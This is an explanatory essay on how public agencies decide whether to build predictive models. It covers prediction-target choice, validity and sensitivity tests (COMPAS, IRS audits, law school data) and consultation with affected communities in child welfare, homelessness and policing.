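The researchers derived their method from past cases. They collected 478 reports of harm from two public databases of AI incidents and from academic work, left out deliberate misuse such as deepfake pornography, and merged similar reports into 261 cases. They added 64 widely used applications and 449 industry case studies, for a total of 774 cases. They rated how much expertise each task required and how well the system had to perform, then noted possible causes of failure and sorted them into seven grids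 over a year of weekly meetings.

Each grid has three levels on each axis, and a team places its idea in one of the nine squares. The three main grids cover whether the model will perform well enough to be useful, whether it will perform worse for some groups in a setting where that matters, and whether its errors will be both common and severe. The other four help a team make those judgements and cover data quality, important facts missing from the data, people's tolerance for mistakes, and how easily someone could notice and correct a mistake.

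Saxena and colleagues illustrate the method with two fraud-detection products from Thomson Reuters. CLEAR helps banks and shops spot suspicious transactions. Its data are clean, and a professional can review a frozen payment, so moderate performance is enough. Fraud Detect scores applications for public benefits, using administrative records, credit reports, housing records and social media. These data are much messier, and a mistake can leave someone without money for food. A government that bought Fraud Detect because CLEAR had worked for banks would be overlooking the differences in data quality and in the harm a mistake can cause.

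The ratings are judgements, but an agency can sometimes do the comparison with arithmetic. Suppose the rent office decides that a six-week delay is acceptable only if at least half of the people it delays are hiding income. It reviews a random sample of old applications and estimates that 200 of the 10,000 applicants each year hide income. If it plans to flag 1,000 people, at most 200 of them (20%) can be hiding income, even with a perfect model, so it can reject the plan before anyone writes code. To meet its standard, the office would have to flag no more than 400 people, and fewer with a realistic model. Alternatively, it could replace the delay with something milder, such as a letter asking applicants to check their figures.

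Another of the paper's comparisons, between two tools used in Allegheny County, is less convincing. Saxena and colleagues argue that the county's screening tool needed excellent performance, because errors can separate families or leave children in danger, and that its data made this unattainable. They contrast it with Hello Baby, which predicts which newborns will enter foster care by the age of three. Hello Baby can tolerate more errors because families may refuse its help and those the model misses still get basic services. This is a good argument for Hello Baby, but an imperfect score still reduced injuries in the Colorado trial, and none of the seven grids has an axis for how well staff do without a tool.

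The researchers also knew how all of these cases had turned out, and knowing the harm a system did makes it easy to place it in the worst square of a grid. A fairer test would have people rate new proposals without knowing their outcomes, then check whether the ratings predicted which ones failed.

### How teams decide in practice

These methods assume that a team stops to ask whether it should build a model, but interviews suggest that many teams don't. *Towards a Non-Ideal Methodological Framework for Responsible ML* (Mothilal, Guha and Ahmed, 2024) reports interviews with 22 people who build machine-learning systems, in ten countries and seven fields, including public health and public services. Sixteen concentrated on measures of fairness but often did not question whether machine learning suited the problem. Only three said they carefully considered the ethical implications of each modelling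 step.

Developers often settled questions of value on their own. One developer's government client wanted a resource distributed "equitably" but did not explain what that meant. The developer's team had to choose among prompt delivery, geographical balance and fair representation of different communities, partly according to which flaws in the data it could fix. The developer called the process of aligning values "mostly informal" and thought things worked out only by coincidence. In another project, an academic adviser walked out of a presentation of a model that predicted students' success. The adviser thought the model would lead to inappropriate advice, but had no complaint about its technical quality. An earlier conversation about the model's purpose might have prevented that.

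Written answers would not solve all of these problems. Seventeen of the 22 participants said their bosses were not available to hear about technical choices that could affect fairness. Eight had worked on government projects where the data arrived on a secure server and they had little control over how officials had collected it, so they could not have answered many of the protocol's questions. Seven said that developers have no incentive to engage with checklists. The sample is small and varied, and only three participants worked for government bodies, but an agency that hires outside developers would likely face these obstacles.

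*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) compares abandoned AI systems from two sources. The first, a public database of AI incidents, yielded 91 abandoned systems. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of these decisions, but 85% of the systems were already in use when their owners abandoned them. In the second, a survey, 28 practitioners described 12 abandoned systems and five that they thought their organisations should have abandoned. Ethical concerns played a part in only three of these 17 cases, while development difficulties, such as poor data or weak performance, played a part in 14 and lack of resources in nine.

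The two sources differ partly because journalists and campaigners report systems that hurt people, while few outsiders hear of a project that ran out of money. The survey was also tiny, and people chose whether to take part. Still, it covers decisions that the database mostly misses. In six of the 12 abandoned systems, the decisive trouble arose while the team was still defining the problem or collecting data.

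One of those six was a system to identify fishing vessels with a high risk of labour abuse. The team could not observe which vessels were offenders, and considered using news reports or a list of illegal fishing boats as a proxy before giving up. The oracle question calls for much the same reasoning, although nothing suggests that the team used a protocol. Two other teams also struggled to find out the true outcomes but stopped only when they were training or evaluating a model, so asking the question earlier could have saved them that work.

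Questions about cost may therefore stop more bad projects than questions about ethics. If the rent office had to estimate the cost of reviewing enough files to label hidden income correctly, even a treasurer with no interest in fairness might reject the plan. But cost can also lead an agency to make a worse choice, such as using the cheap proxy it already has or buying another company's product. Several respondents said their organisations had found it easier or cheaper to outsource. Abandoned projects can also be revived, so Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations write down the conditions for reopening them.

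### Whether the questions change decisions

Coston and colleagues criticise many existing checklists for their "deploy by default" framing. A team that asks whether it has completed every step before release has already assumed it will release the model, and may dismiss concerns in order to do so. Yes-or-no questions make this worse because a team can tick them off without discussion. Coston and colleagues want the agency to ask whether a model is appropriate at all, and Kawakami and colleagues also start by asking whether to go ahead.

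The guidebook only partly avoids the problem. Its designers did not want yes-or-no questions, but the full list includes whether the benefits outweigh the harms and whether the team can mitigate bias in the model. Some governance questions are about whether managers support the tool and whether staff understand why it could be valuable. An agency needs to know these things if it goes ahead, but a team could easily treat the questions as advice on winning people over. This matters less if the agency must answer the questions about goals first and can drop the project at that point.

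There is little evidence that any of these methods changes what agencies do. Coston and colleagues offer an untested sketch. The agencies that worked on the guidebook planned to try it, but its designers left the question of whether it works to future research. Saxena and colleagues applied their grids only to systems whose results were already known. Kenneth Holstein is an author of all three papers, so independent trials would be especially useful. Most of the practitioners in Chappidi and Singh's survey reported no formal process for deciding whether to build, which makes it hard to compare agencies that use such questions with agencies that don't.

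Agencies may already know what the questions are meant to bring out. Kawakami and colleagues describe a developer whose leaders wanted a model to find fraud where nobody suspected any. The developer thought the leaders saw it as a "cool thing we could do", and realised that it would produce more referrals than the agency could investigate. A workshop could have recorded that objection, but the leaders could still have ignored it. In *Recentering Validity Considerations through Early-Stage Deliberations Around AI and Policy Design*, an earlier position paper, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2023) ask what role regulation might play in giving such discussions "sufficient teeth". Some governments now require agencies to complete a questionnaire.

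An agency can also commit to a stopping rule before it has spent much money. The rent office could agree to reject recorded overpayments as a target if fewer than half of those it reviews involve hidden income. In the flagged files, 60 out of 300 did, so if other files were similar, the office would have to find a better target or give up the model.

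## Statistical checks on what a model predicts

An agency that rejects one prediction target often has others, and it can compare the candidates on past records before any official sees a score. The simplest check needs only two or more recorded outcomes. Coston's test of discriminant validity also needs a record of whatever the model is not supposed to predict, and a sensitivity analysis needs an assumption about how many records are wrong.

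### One model for each target

Suppose the rent office wants to give its 100 debt-counselling places to the tenants most likely to get into serious trouble. Either of two recorded outcomes would be a defensible target for the model to predict, falling two months behind with the rent or receiving an eviction notice. The developers train one model on each outcome, using the same inputs and past cases, and score the same 1,000 tenants with both. The two models' top 100 lists share 60 names.

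| | Tenants | Of whom shift workers |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 60 | 24 |
| On the arrears list only | 40 | 8 |
| On the eviction list only | 40 | 28 |

Two random lists of 100 would share about 10 names, so the models have a lot in common. But 80 tenants would get a place under one target and not the other, and shift workers would get 32 places under the arrears model and 52 under the eviction model. The models' AUCs would not have shown any of this. Officials can read the files of some of those 80 tenants and discuss which tenants the scheme is meant for.

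Some of the difference between the lists may be due to chance, because models trained on the same target also disagree when developers use different samples of cases. The office should therefore retrain the arrears model several times on different samples and count how many names change. If about 40 in 100 change even when the target stays the same, the comparison is weak evidence that the choice of target matters.

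### Choosing among targets when places are limited

Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, compared these two sources of disagreement. They used a partly synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, and trained a model on each of that study's three targets: total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. They also considered every weighted mix of the three predictions, after putting them on a common scale:

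$$\text{score} = \alpha_1 \hat{y}_1 + \alpha_2 \hat{y}_2 + \alpha_3 \hat{y}_3, \qquad \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 = 1$$

Agencies already use such mixes. Allegheny County ranks homeless people for housing by adding up their predicted chances of inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency-room visits.

The researchers looked at the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest. For most outcomes, the share these patients accounted for differed by less than five percentage points between models, but the share of these patients who were Black differed by more than ten. By choosing a different model, a hospital could therefore considerably change who gets help while giving up little on most outcomes.

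They then searched for the mix that would select the most Black patients, and found one with 95% of the weight on chronic conditions, 5% on total cost and none on avoidable cost. This is almost the same as the chronic-conditions model, so a hospital would gain little by mixing in this case, although the paper calls the result a "best of both worlds" solution. A hospital might gain more with other data. In one of the paper's simulations, one model favoured young patients and another favoured old ones, and only a mix of the two reached a group concentrated in middle age.

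For each patient, the researchers also calculated the best and worst rank that any mix of targets could give. Changing the weights could move nearly 5% of patients into or out of the selected group. When they kept a single target and allowed slightly less accurate models, the figure was between 1% and 2%. The two percentages have different denominators, so the comparison is rough, but the choice of target seems to have mattered more than the choice among similar models. The researchers also counted total cost as a reasonable target, so a hospital that had already rejected cost would find fewer patients whose selection depended on the weights.

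Patients whom every mix selects have the best claim to a place. When Watson-Daniels and colleagues selected the top 10%, these patients made up more than half of those selected. The researchers suggest that if this share is very low, an agency should deliberate further about its model and may be less willing to adopt one at all.

### Two ways to choose tax audits

American tax data show how much a small change in a model's target can matter. For *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), Black, Elzayn and colleagues worked with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which can audit only a small share of taxpayers. They trained one model to predict whether a taxpayer had understated their tax by at least $200, and another of the same type to predict the amount understated. Each model selected the same number of people, about 1.1 million a year.

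| | Chance of misreporting | Expected amount |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue recovered | $3.05 billion | $10.22 billion |
| Cost of the audits | $0.08 billion | $0.50 billion |
| Audits that found no substantial error | 3.5% | 23.3% |
| Overlap with the list of largest true errors | 0% | 23% |

The first model concentrated audits on people with low-to-middle and middle incomes and selected nobody from the top fifth. The second shifted audits towards people with high incomes. The first was better on accuracy alone, since 96.5% of its audits found errors, but most of those errors were small. A simpler model that predicted the chance of misreporting was wrong more often, but its audits recovered twice as much money.

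The second model would also send auditors to about 262,000 people a year who had made no substantial error, compared with 39,000 for the first model. Revenue doesn't measure the burden on these people, and how much weight to give it is a judgement.

The choice of target also affects racial gaps. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely as other claimants to be audited.

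The researchers simulated two targets. A model that targeted overclaimed credits selected Black claimants at a higher rate than others, while a model that targeted all underreported tax selected them at a lower rate. The claimants who underreported the most tax mostly did so by leaving out business income, and they were disproportionately not Black. Black claimants more often seemed to break the rules on which children a taxpayer may claim, and those errors count as overclaimed credits. Targeting all underreported tax would find more of it, but each audit would cost more. The IRS may have had practical reasons for its narrower target, but this policy choice had a large racial effect.

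Both studies relied on about 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, so the researchers knew the true errors even for people no model would have picked. An agency without random checks can compare its lists, but it can't tell which one is more accurate.

### Testing for an outcome the model should not predict

Coston's test is for cases like the rent office's, where the overpayment score may mostly identify people with irregular jobs. Irregular pay does cause overpayments, so some correlation is expected, and the office needs a way to decide how much correlation is acceptable. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* proposes that the score should predict the permissible outcomes better than the impermissible one.

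The office first names at least one permissible outcome, such as a recorded overpayment, and one impermissible outcome, such as having an irregular job. It then recalibrates the score to each outcome, using cases set aside for this purpose. Suppose that among applicants with a score of 20%, about 20% have an overpayment and 70% have an irregular job. A score of 20% then becomes a prediction of 20% for an overpayment and 70% for an irregular job. Without this step, the office would treat predictions of overpayment as predictions of job type, and would underestimate how well the score predicts job type.

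Next, the office measures how wrong each prediction was for each applicant in a fresh set of cases. One measure of this error, or loss, is the squared gap between the prediction and the actual value. For a shift worker with a score of 20% and no overpayment, the loss is 0.20², or 0.04, for overpayment and 0.30², or 0.09, for job type, so the score predicted overpayment better than job type for this person. The office subtracts one loss from the other for every applicant and tests whether the loss for job type tends to be larger.

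When there are several permissible outcomes, the office ranks the losses for each person, from the best-predicted outcome to the worst. It then tests whether the impermissible outcome has a worse average rank than expected by chance. This test is weaker than the paper's definition of validity, which requires the model to predict the impermissible outcome worse than every permissible one. Suppose there are three permissible outcomes and the impermissible one always ranks third out of four. Its average rank is 3, worse than the 2.5 expected by chance, so the model passes even though it predicts one of the permissible outcomes worse than the impermissible one for every person. An agency should therefore also run the test against each permissible outcome separately.

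### What a failure to pass means

The test limits the risk of declaring a model valid when it isn't, usually to 5%, but doesn't limit the risk of failing a valid model. A model that predicts overpayments better than job types do could fail because the office had only 200 cases to test it on. Failing therefore means only that the office has not established the model's validity.

If a model doesn't pass, Coston recommends collecting more test data first. If it still doesn't pass, the agency should reconsider its choice of target before it trains another model. An agency that keeps adjusting its model until one version passes will eventually get a pass by luck. So it should list all the models and impermissible outcomes it plans to test at the start, and the standard of evidence becomes stricter as the list grows.

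### Results for law school admissions

Coston tried the test on American data about law students. The main model used admission-test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The impermissible ones were gender and race, with race recorded only as white or non-white. Two further models used a training method designed to remove information about race or gender from the score.

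The test established validity with respect to gender. Of the four outcomes, the main model predicted gender worst for 45.7% of students and best for 2.4%. The test did not establish validity with respect to race for either the main model or the model trained to hide race. The main model predicted race best for 91% of students. Both models would have passed the test for race without recalibration.

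The AUCs suggest that these two results for race are not equally worrying.

| Outcome | AUC, main model | AUC, model trained to hide race |
|---|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Overall grades | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Race | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The main model ranks students by race far better than by any measure of success, which is a serious problem for an admissions tool. The other model carries much less information about race, and it may have failed mainly because 93% of the students were white. Recalibration would turn a score with no information into a predicted 93% chance of being white for every student, with an average squared error of 0.93 × 0.07, or about 0.07. The same score would have an error of 0.25 for predicting whether grades are above the median, because half the students' grades are, so race would look much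 easier to predict than grades even though the score is useless for both.

Coston's results for family income show the same effect. About 8% of students were in the highest income category, and the model identified them barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.54. Yet its loss was lower for income than for grades in 92% of cases. Recalibration adjusts the score to each outcome's base rate, but rare or very common outcomes can still have low losses.

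Comparing errors can make a bad model pass, especially when an agency predicts rare events, because even a useless score has a low error for a rare outcome. Only 5% of rent office applications lead to an overpayment. If 30% of applicants have irregular jobs, a useless score has an error of about 0.05 for overpayments and 0.21 for job types, so it would pass easily. The office should also compare the score's AUCs for the two outcomes, or measure how much the score improves on a constant guess for each.

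The student data have other weaknesses. Some records were missing, particularly for non-white applicants. A student's grades may also depend on which school admitted them, which is a form of decision dependence.

### What COMPAS shows about the test

Coston also applied the test to COMPAS scores. The permissible outcome was re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible outcomes were being under 25 and being Black. Age was included to test whether the score measures any risk beyond youth, which is a separate question from whether a court may consider age.

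COMPAS did not pass the test for age. Its AUC was 0.70 for re-arrest and 0.69 for being under 25, so the score predicts whether a defendant is young about as well as it predicts re-arrest. The test result is harder to interpret than the AUCs because fewer defendants were under 25 than were re-arrested, which lowers the loss for age.

The result for race narrowly missed statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.0255. The threshold was 0.025 because Coston tested two hypotheses. If Coston had tested race alone, the threshold would have been 0.05 and the result would have been significant. Reporting the actual result as a finding that COMPAS predicts race would be a mistake.

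A clear pass would not have settled much either, because the test can't show whether re-arrest is a good record of crime, and the data leave out defendants who stayed in jail.

### How much error would change the conclusion

An agency that knows its records are flawed can use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how large the flaws would have to be to overturn its findings. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, developed one for courts, where some people reoffend without being caught. To keep the main analysis simple, they assumed that everyone arrested again had reoffended and that the records for Black defendants were complete. The assumed error is then the share of White defendants who reoffended without being arrested.

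Let *N* be the number of White defendants with no new arrest, *F* the number of those whom the model flagged, and *H* the number who secretly reoffended. If the model flagged all of the hidden reoffenders, they were never false flags. If it flagged none of them, all *F* false flags remain. The true false-flag rate therefore lies between two limits:

$$\frac{F-H}{N-H} \;\le\; \text{true false-flag rate} \;\le\; \frac{F}{N-H}$$

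In ProPublica's data, *N* is 1,488 and *F* is 349. The table uses these counts in this formula and in similar ones for the other measures. The AUC ranges are from Fogliato and colleagues.

| | False-flag rate | Missed rate | Share of flags that were correct | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants, as recorded | 23% | 48% | 59% | 0.69 |
| If 5% secretly reoffended | 17–26% | 42–54% | 59–74% | 0.63–0.76 |
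| If 12% secretly reoffended | 5–29% | 37–60% | 59–94% | 0.51–0.84 |
| Black defendants, as recorded | 45% | 28% | 63% | 0.69 |

If 12% of White defendants were hidden reoffenders, the two groups' reoffending rates would be equal. White defendants would still have a lower false-flag rate and a higher missed rate than Black defendants, so ProPublica's main finding would hold. Northpointe's defence, that a flag was about equally likely to be correct for both races, is much more sensitive to this error. With 12% hidden reoffenders, between 59% and 94% of the flags on White defendants could be correct.

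Unrecorded reoffending can also change the result of a calibration test. COMPAS scores appeared equally well calibrated for Black and White defendants, but they would fail a standard test if 20 White defendants with a score of 8, where the gap between the races was already largest, had reoffended without being recorded. If no more than a tenth of reoffenders at any score could be unrecorded, it would take 30.

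Errors in the records can also create an apparent bias. A model that researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing data overestimated the risk of re-arrest for White offenders. This apparent bias would disappear if 6.9% of White reoffenders had escaped arrest. In that case, a court that lowered White offenders' scores to correct it might make those scores less accurate.

### Several errors at once

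Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, extended this method to other fairness measures and other kinds of error. Besides wrong labels, they considered people missing from the data and outcomes that the organisation's other policies had affected. All 14 standard datasets they examined had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three. In a well-known dataset on incomes, a model trained to have equal error rates could be as unfair as the measure allows if up to 5% of labels were wrong and up to 5% of people were missing.

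Comparisons of how often a flag is correct were the most fragile, and comparisons of how many people the model flags in each group were the least fragile. The second kind is less fragile because it uses the recorded outcome least, but this also means it can't show whether the flags were deserved, so its lower fragility isn't a reason to prefer it.

These are worst cases, and the real error may do much less damage. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) deliberately corrupted labels at increasing rates and measured the effect on fairness. A rate of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, produced significant differences between groups in some datasets, but in COMPAS and one other dataset even the maximum rate did not. The damage was greater where the other inputs revealed more about a person's group.

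An agency can narrow the range by making further assumptions, but they have to be realistic. For example, if the chance that a reoffender escapes arrest doesn't depend on anything in their file, the agency can calculate the COMPAS missed rate exactly. But police may well be more likely to catch someone with a long record. Fawkes and colleagues warn that such assumptions can create a false sense of security, and advise running the analysis with as few as possible before adding more.

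The most useful result for an agency is how much error would change its conclusion, because it can then check for that much error. Suppose the rent office calculates that the equal false-flag rates in its two districts could be misleading if more than 3% of northern applicants have an undiscovered overpayment. It can review 300 randomly chosen northern files. If it finds 15 undiscovered overpayments, or 5%, it can no longer rely on the comparison.

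### What historical data cannot settle

Someone must decide which outcomes are acceptable before running any of these checks. Coston treated re-arrest as permissible only to illustrate the method, and said this was not a recommendation to build models on it. One law school might object to a score that identifies rich applicants, while a school that depends on fees might not, and the data can't show which school is right.

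The checks can also fail together if every recorded outcome has the same bias. At the rent office, overpayments, refused payments and fraud referrals all depend on an investigator opening a file. If investigators rarely open files from the northern district, models trained on all three outcomes will miss the same people. Their lists might share 95 names out of 100, which would look reassuring. The test of discriminant validity would not help, because it works only if the permissible outcomes measure the intended outcome better than the impermissible one does. A sensitivity analysis could allow for the missing cases, but only if someone suspected they existed.

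The records also don't show whether people want the agency to act on the score. The rent office could find a target that passes every check and still have no evidence on whether the applicants who would face a six-week delay find it acceptable.

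## Consulting the people affected

The rent office would have to ask applicants whether they could accept a six-week delay. They might also describe harms that are missing from its records. Suppose local landlords start eviction proceedings after a month of arrears. Some families would then lose their homes if they waited six weeks rather than three, but the office records only the date of each payment.

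*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for scheduling school start times in Boston that aimed to cut the cost of buses and improve racial equity. The designers did not account for families with children at several schools. The new times would have been hardest on low-income parents, who tend to have inflexible working hours, and the city never adopted them.

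People can also say which of a model's errors they mind most, and whether they want the model at all.

### Four forms of consultation

Some forms of consultation give people much more influence than others.

| Form | What the rent office might do | What applicants could change |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Publish a leaflet about the model | Nothing directly |
| Asking for preferences | Survey applicants on whether to flag 500 or 1,000 people | Whatever the survey asks about |
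| Deliberating | Bring applicants, investigators and managers together for a day to question the plan | Anything they can persuade the office to change |
| Giving power to stop | Require a tenants' council to approve the model before the office uses it | Whether the model goes ahead |

In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of participation as rungs on a ladder, by how much power citizens had. An agency can describe any of these forms as "community engagement", but most AI projects would be on the lower rungs. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) cites a survey of more than 80 papers on participation in AI design, in which most projects used communities as sources of information and gave them no share in the decision. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which advises the city on welfare, could object to a model but not veto it.

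Giving affected people the power to stop a project raises the problem of deciding whose refusal counts. Salaried applicants who would get their money sooner with the model may not want a council of shift workers to reject it for them.

The type of question also affects what feedback people can give. Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, point out that broad questions about a system often leave its proxies and training data unexplained, so people can't criticise them. Narrow questions give developers answers they can use directly, but a survey about which group should come first doesn't let people say that the agency is solving the wrong problem.

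### Fairness questions that assume a model

Cheng and colleagues studied how people without technical training judge the fairness of a model like Allegheny County's child-welfare tool. They interviewed four parents and eight social-work students, five of whom had experience as social workers. In video calls of about 90 minutes, the participants explored synthetic cases based on the county's records.

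The researchers asked whether a fair model should follow each of three rules. They repeated the question for five characteristics, such as the child's age and the family's race, which gave 60 answers for each rule.

| Rule | Share of answers in favour |
|---|---|
| Equal false-flag rates and equal missed rates across groups | 67% |
| The same share of each group flagged | 43% |
| The characteristic left out of the model | 42% |

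The results for the last two rules differ by a single answer. Even the clear preference for equal error rates is hard to act on, because the percentages combine answers to different questions. Some participants thought the interviewer was asking whether equal rates would be enough to make a model fair. Others thought the question was whether a fair model must have them, or whether developers should force a model to have them. One parent and one student rejected both kinds of equality for every characteristic, at least partly because they disliked the idea of forcing the numbers to match.

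Several participants also opposed making the model less accurate for one group to equalise error rates, including one who had endorsed equal rates for all five characteristics. When base rates differ, developers may have no other way to equalise error rates. An agency that retrained its model because 67% of answers favoured equal error rates could therefore make a change that some of those in favour had opposed.

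Participants then compared 14 pairs of cases and said which, if either, the model should treat as higher risk. They all agreed on only one pair, in which one allegation was more serious than the other. When two cases differed only in the child's age, six participants rated the younger child as higher risk and five rated the children equally. Comparisons became harder as the cases differed in more ways, and the researchers had already left out most of the 100 or so facts that a real model uses.

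The objections that Cheng and colleagues report all concern the model's details. Participants could say they disliked using an algorithm at all, but every task started from an existing model. Four of the researchers, including Logan Stapleton, later worked on a study that asked more open questions about child welfare. According to Kuo and colleagues, that study found that community members and social workers had major concerns about existing predictive tools and wanted fundamentally different kinds of technological support. The two studies had different participants, so the more open questions may not fully explain the different responses.

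The choice of participants probably mattered as well. One student wanted the model to prioritise people of colour because they were most in need of help, but a mother who fears losing her children might not see a high score as help. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not interview parents who had dealt with Allegheny's child-welfare system.

### What comic strips revealed about a housing tool

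Kuo and colleagues did consult people affected by a predictive tool, which had ranked homeless people for housing in an American county for more than two years. They spoke to 12 people who were or had been homeless, five staff of non-profit services and four county workers. The paper gives the tool a pseudonym, but the technical reports it cites are about the Allegheny County tool mentioned earlier, which predicts emergency-room visits, mental health admissions and jail bookings.

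Many homeless people have difficulty reading, so the researchers turned the county's long technical reports into eight short comic strips, each covering one stage of building or using the model. A participant saw a few panels that set up a choice, such as which outcomes to predict, and then a blank panel with an open question. After answering, the participant read some anonymous answers from earlier interviews and then saw what the county had chosen. People met the researchers one at a time, so nobody had to criticise the tool in front of the staff who ran it.

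Some participants objected to the tool's purpose because they thought everyone had a right to housing, and that the county should build more of it or help people before they became homeless. No change to the model would meet that objection. The county could reply that it has housing for fewer than half of those who need it each year, so it has to choose. Some participants accepted the need to choose but objected to the model's target. One service provider thought the three outcomes measured the cost to powerful institutions more than harm to people.

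Other objections concerned the data. A county worker described someone who goes to the emergency room every week, then moves into a tent and stops going. The record would look better even though the person's health is probably worse. A formerly homeless man had gone to hospital in severe pain and left after staff searched him three times because of his history. Participants also said that free clinics often keep no records the model could use, and that people new to the street may have no history with the county. A service provider expected the tool to give a very low score to a young woman newly on the street alone, although she might be in more danger than someone who had lived there for years.

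Participants seemed to mind missed cases among people who avoid public services more than any other error. The developers could not have found this by testing the model on its target, because these people do not have the recorded outcome. Participants may be wrong about how common such cases are, but they know where to look for them. The county could check some of their claims, for example by having outreach workers find people whose hospital visits had suddenly stopped.

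The interviews suggest that people without AI expertise could say useful things about the tool, though county workers said their colleagues doubted this. Service providers had discussed the older questionnaire's questions with the county at least once a year. The county held some focus groups and information sessions before it introduced the model, but participants knew of no follow-up. The questionnaire had serious faults too. It asked people whether they had exchanged sex for money, and the county worried that such questions would make them relive traumatic experiences.

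The county had already invested in the tool before the interviews, so it had a reason to prefer small repairs over changing the tool's purpose. Kuo and colleagues recommend using the comic strips earlier, while a project is still a proposal.

### Objections to an idea and to its implementation

A UK workshop on police use of AI asked people about tools before adoption, though police forces already used some of them. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes the day of discussion among 15 police participants, 11 community representatives and four academics. They worked in six mixed groups, which the organisers reshuffled at lunch, and considered 13 uses of AI with racial bias in mind. For each use, they read a short information sheet, rated the risk on a scale whose highest rating meant "do not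 deploy", and wrote down their reasons and any checks they would require.

The table shows how many groups gave each rating to six of the 13 uses. Some groups ran out of time or gave no rating.

| Use of AI | Low risk | Medium risk | Do not deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting who will reoffend | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 0 | 3 | 2 |
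| Transcribing or translating calls and statements | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Mapping crime hotspots | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Live facial recognition | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The paper's abstract says that participants rejected three uses outright. These are the first three rows, where the average rating was above medium. But only predicting reoffending was unacceptable to every group that rated it, and most groups would have allowed predicting victims under strict conditions.

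Participants objected to predicting who will reoffend at all. They thought bias was built into it and doubted that a score would prevent any crimes. Some suggested asking what would help a person not to reoffend, such as housing or a job, which is the difference between ranking people by need and ranking them by benefit. Participants accepted hotspot mapping as a way to plan where officers go, but objected to how police forces do it. They did not want the maps to rely on arrest records or to be used mainly to increase arrests. The objection to increasing arrests is arguably about the purpose of the maps, so objections to purpose and objections to method are not always easy to separate.

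These ratings would have been hard to predict from published research, which has documented racial bias in hotspot mapping and facial recognition as well as in risk scores. The groups accepted live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist, only for serious crimes and with checks for bias. An agency that relies on such approval has to keep checking that the conditions are met. In March 2026, after the workshop, Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition because a study it had commissioned found significantly different performance for Black people.

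### Who takes part and what to do when they disagree

The organisers of the police workshop recruited mainly through the network of the Police Race Action Plan, a national programme to reduce racial disparities. Most of the community representatives had therefore worked with the police before. Jorgensen and colleagues acknowledge that this left out people who think working with the police is the wrong strategy. They warn police forces and companies not to cite the ratings as evidence of community support for a technology.

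The housing study may have a similar gap. The researchers reached homeless people through county workers and service providers, which was probably the most considerate way to do it. But people who avoid services are hard to reach that way, and participants expected the model to miss those same people.

Confidence also affects who speaks. Some community representatives at the police workshop were reluctant to talk at first because they lacked technical knowledge. Many police participants knew no more about AI but needed less encouragement to speak. Each group filled in one sheet, so a medium rating could reflect either a consensus or a compromise that the community members disliked.

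Even a well-chosen group will disagree. In the child-welfare study, one parent thought including race would let racism into the model, while a student thought it could help correct racial bias. In the housing study, a service provider asked how a system could be fair if it ignored race, while a homeless Black participant did not think race should matter. Cheng and colleagues suggest settling disagreements about individual cases by a voting rule or further discussion. A vote is risky when people have understood the question differently, so discussion should come first.

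Some disagreements are partly about facts, which an agency can test. It could show participants how the ranking differs with and without race as an input, then ask them again. If they still disagree, the agency should publish each group's views and explain its choice.

### Who was invited to Allegheny's meetings

Allegheny County's Department of Human Services says it held six meetings specifically about its child-welfare tool, but its published account includes little of what people said there. The first three collected feedback from "key external stakeholders and funders". The county then held three open community meetings to discuss the work so far, the timetable and the results, and invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the ACLU. It also gave updates to existing bodies such as its Children's Cabinet.

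This account appears under the question of whether the local community was involved in the decision to use the tool, but it doesn't mention anyone being asked whether to use it. The county says the feedback influenced the project throughout, but gives no example. Pandey and Saxena found one topic recorded in an evaluation the county commissioned. People wanted to know whether the tool would collect or share new data about families, and presenters explained that it used only data the county already held.

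Scott Hollander, who runs KidsVoice, an organisation that represents children in the child-welfare system, told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) that he had been at several meetings and thought people took the comments seriously. But he spoke for children's advocates, who may see an investigation differently from the parents being investigated.

The county went further for a later tool. *Community Engagement* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2020) lists feedback sessions with families who had received prevention services, with a particular focus on fathers. However, accepting a prevention service is very different from facing an investigation.

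### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena think Allegheny's meetings illustrate a general problem, which they call the legibility trap. They borrow the idea of legibility from the political scientist James Scott, who argued that states simplify social life into standard categories so that they can administer it. Public agencies have to show that they consulted people, so they count meetings, record attendance and sort comments into themes they chose in advance. A worry about data security fits these themes easily, but a demand to abandon the project does not, so it tends to disappear from the record.

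If this is right, better record-keeping will not help much. An agency could hold more meetings and categorize the comments more carefully and still have no place to record the strongest objection. A law that requires consultation could fail in the same way, because officials would comply by producing the same kind of record.

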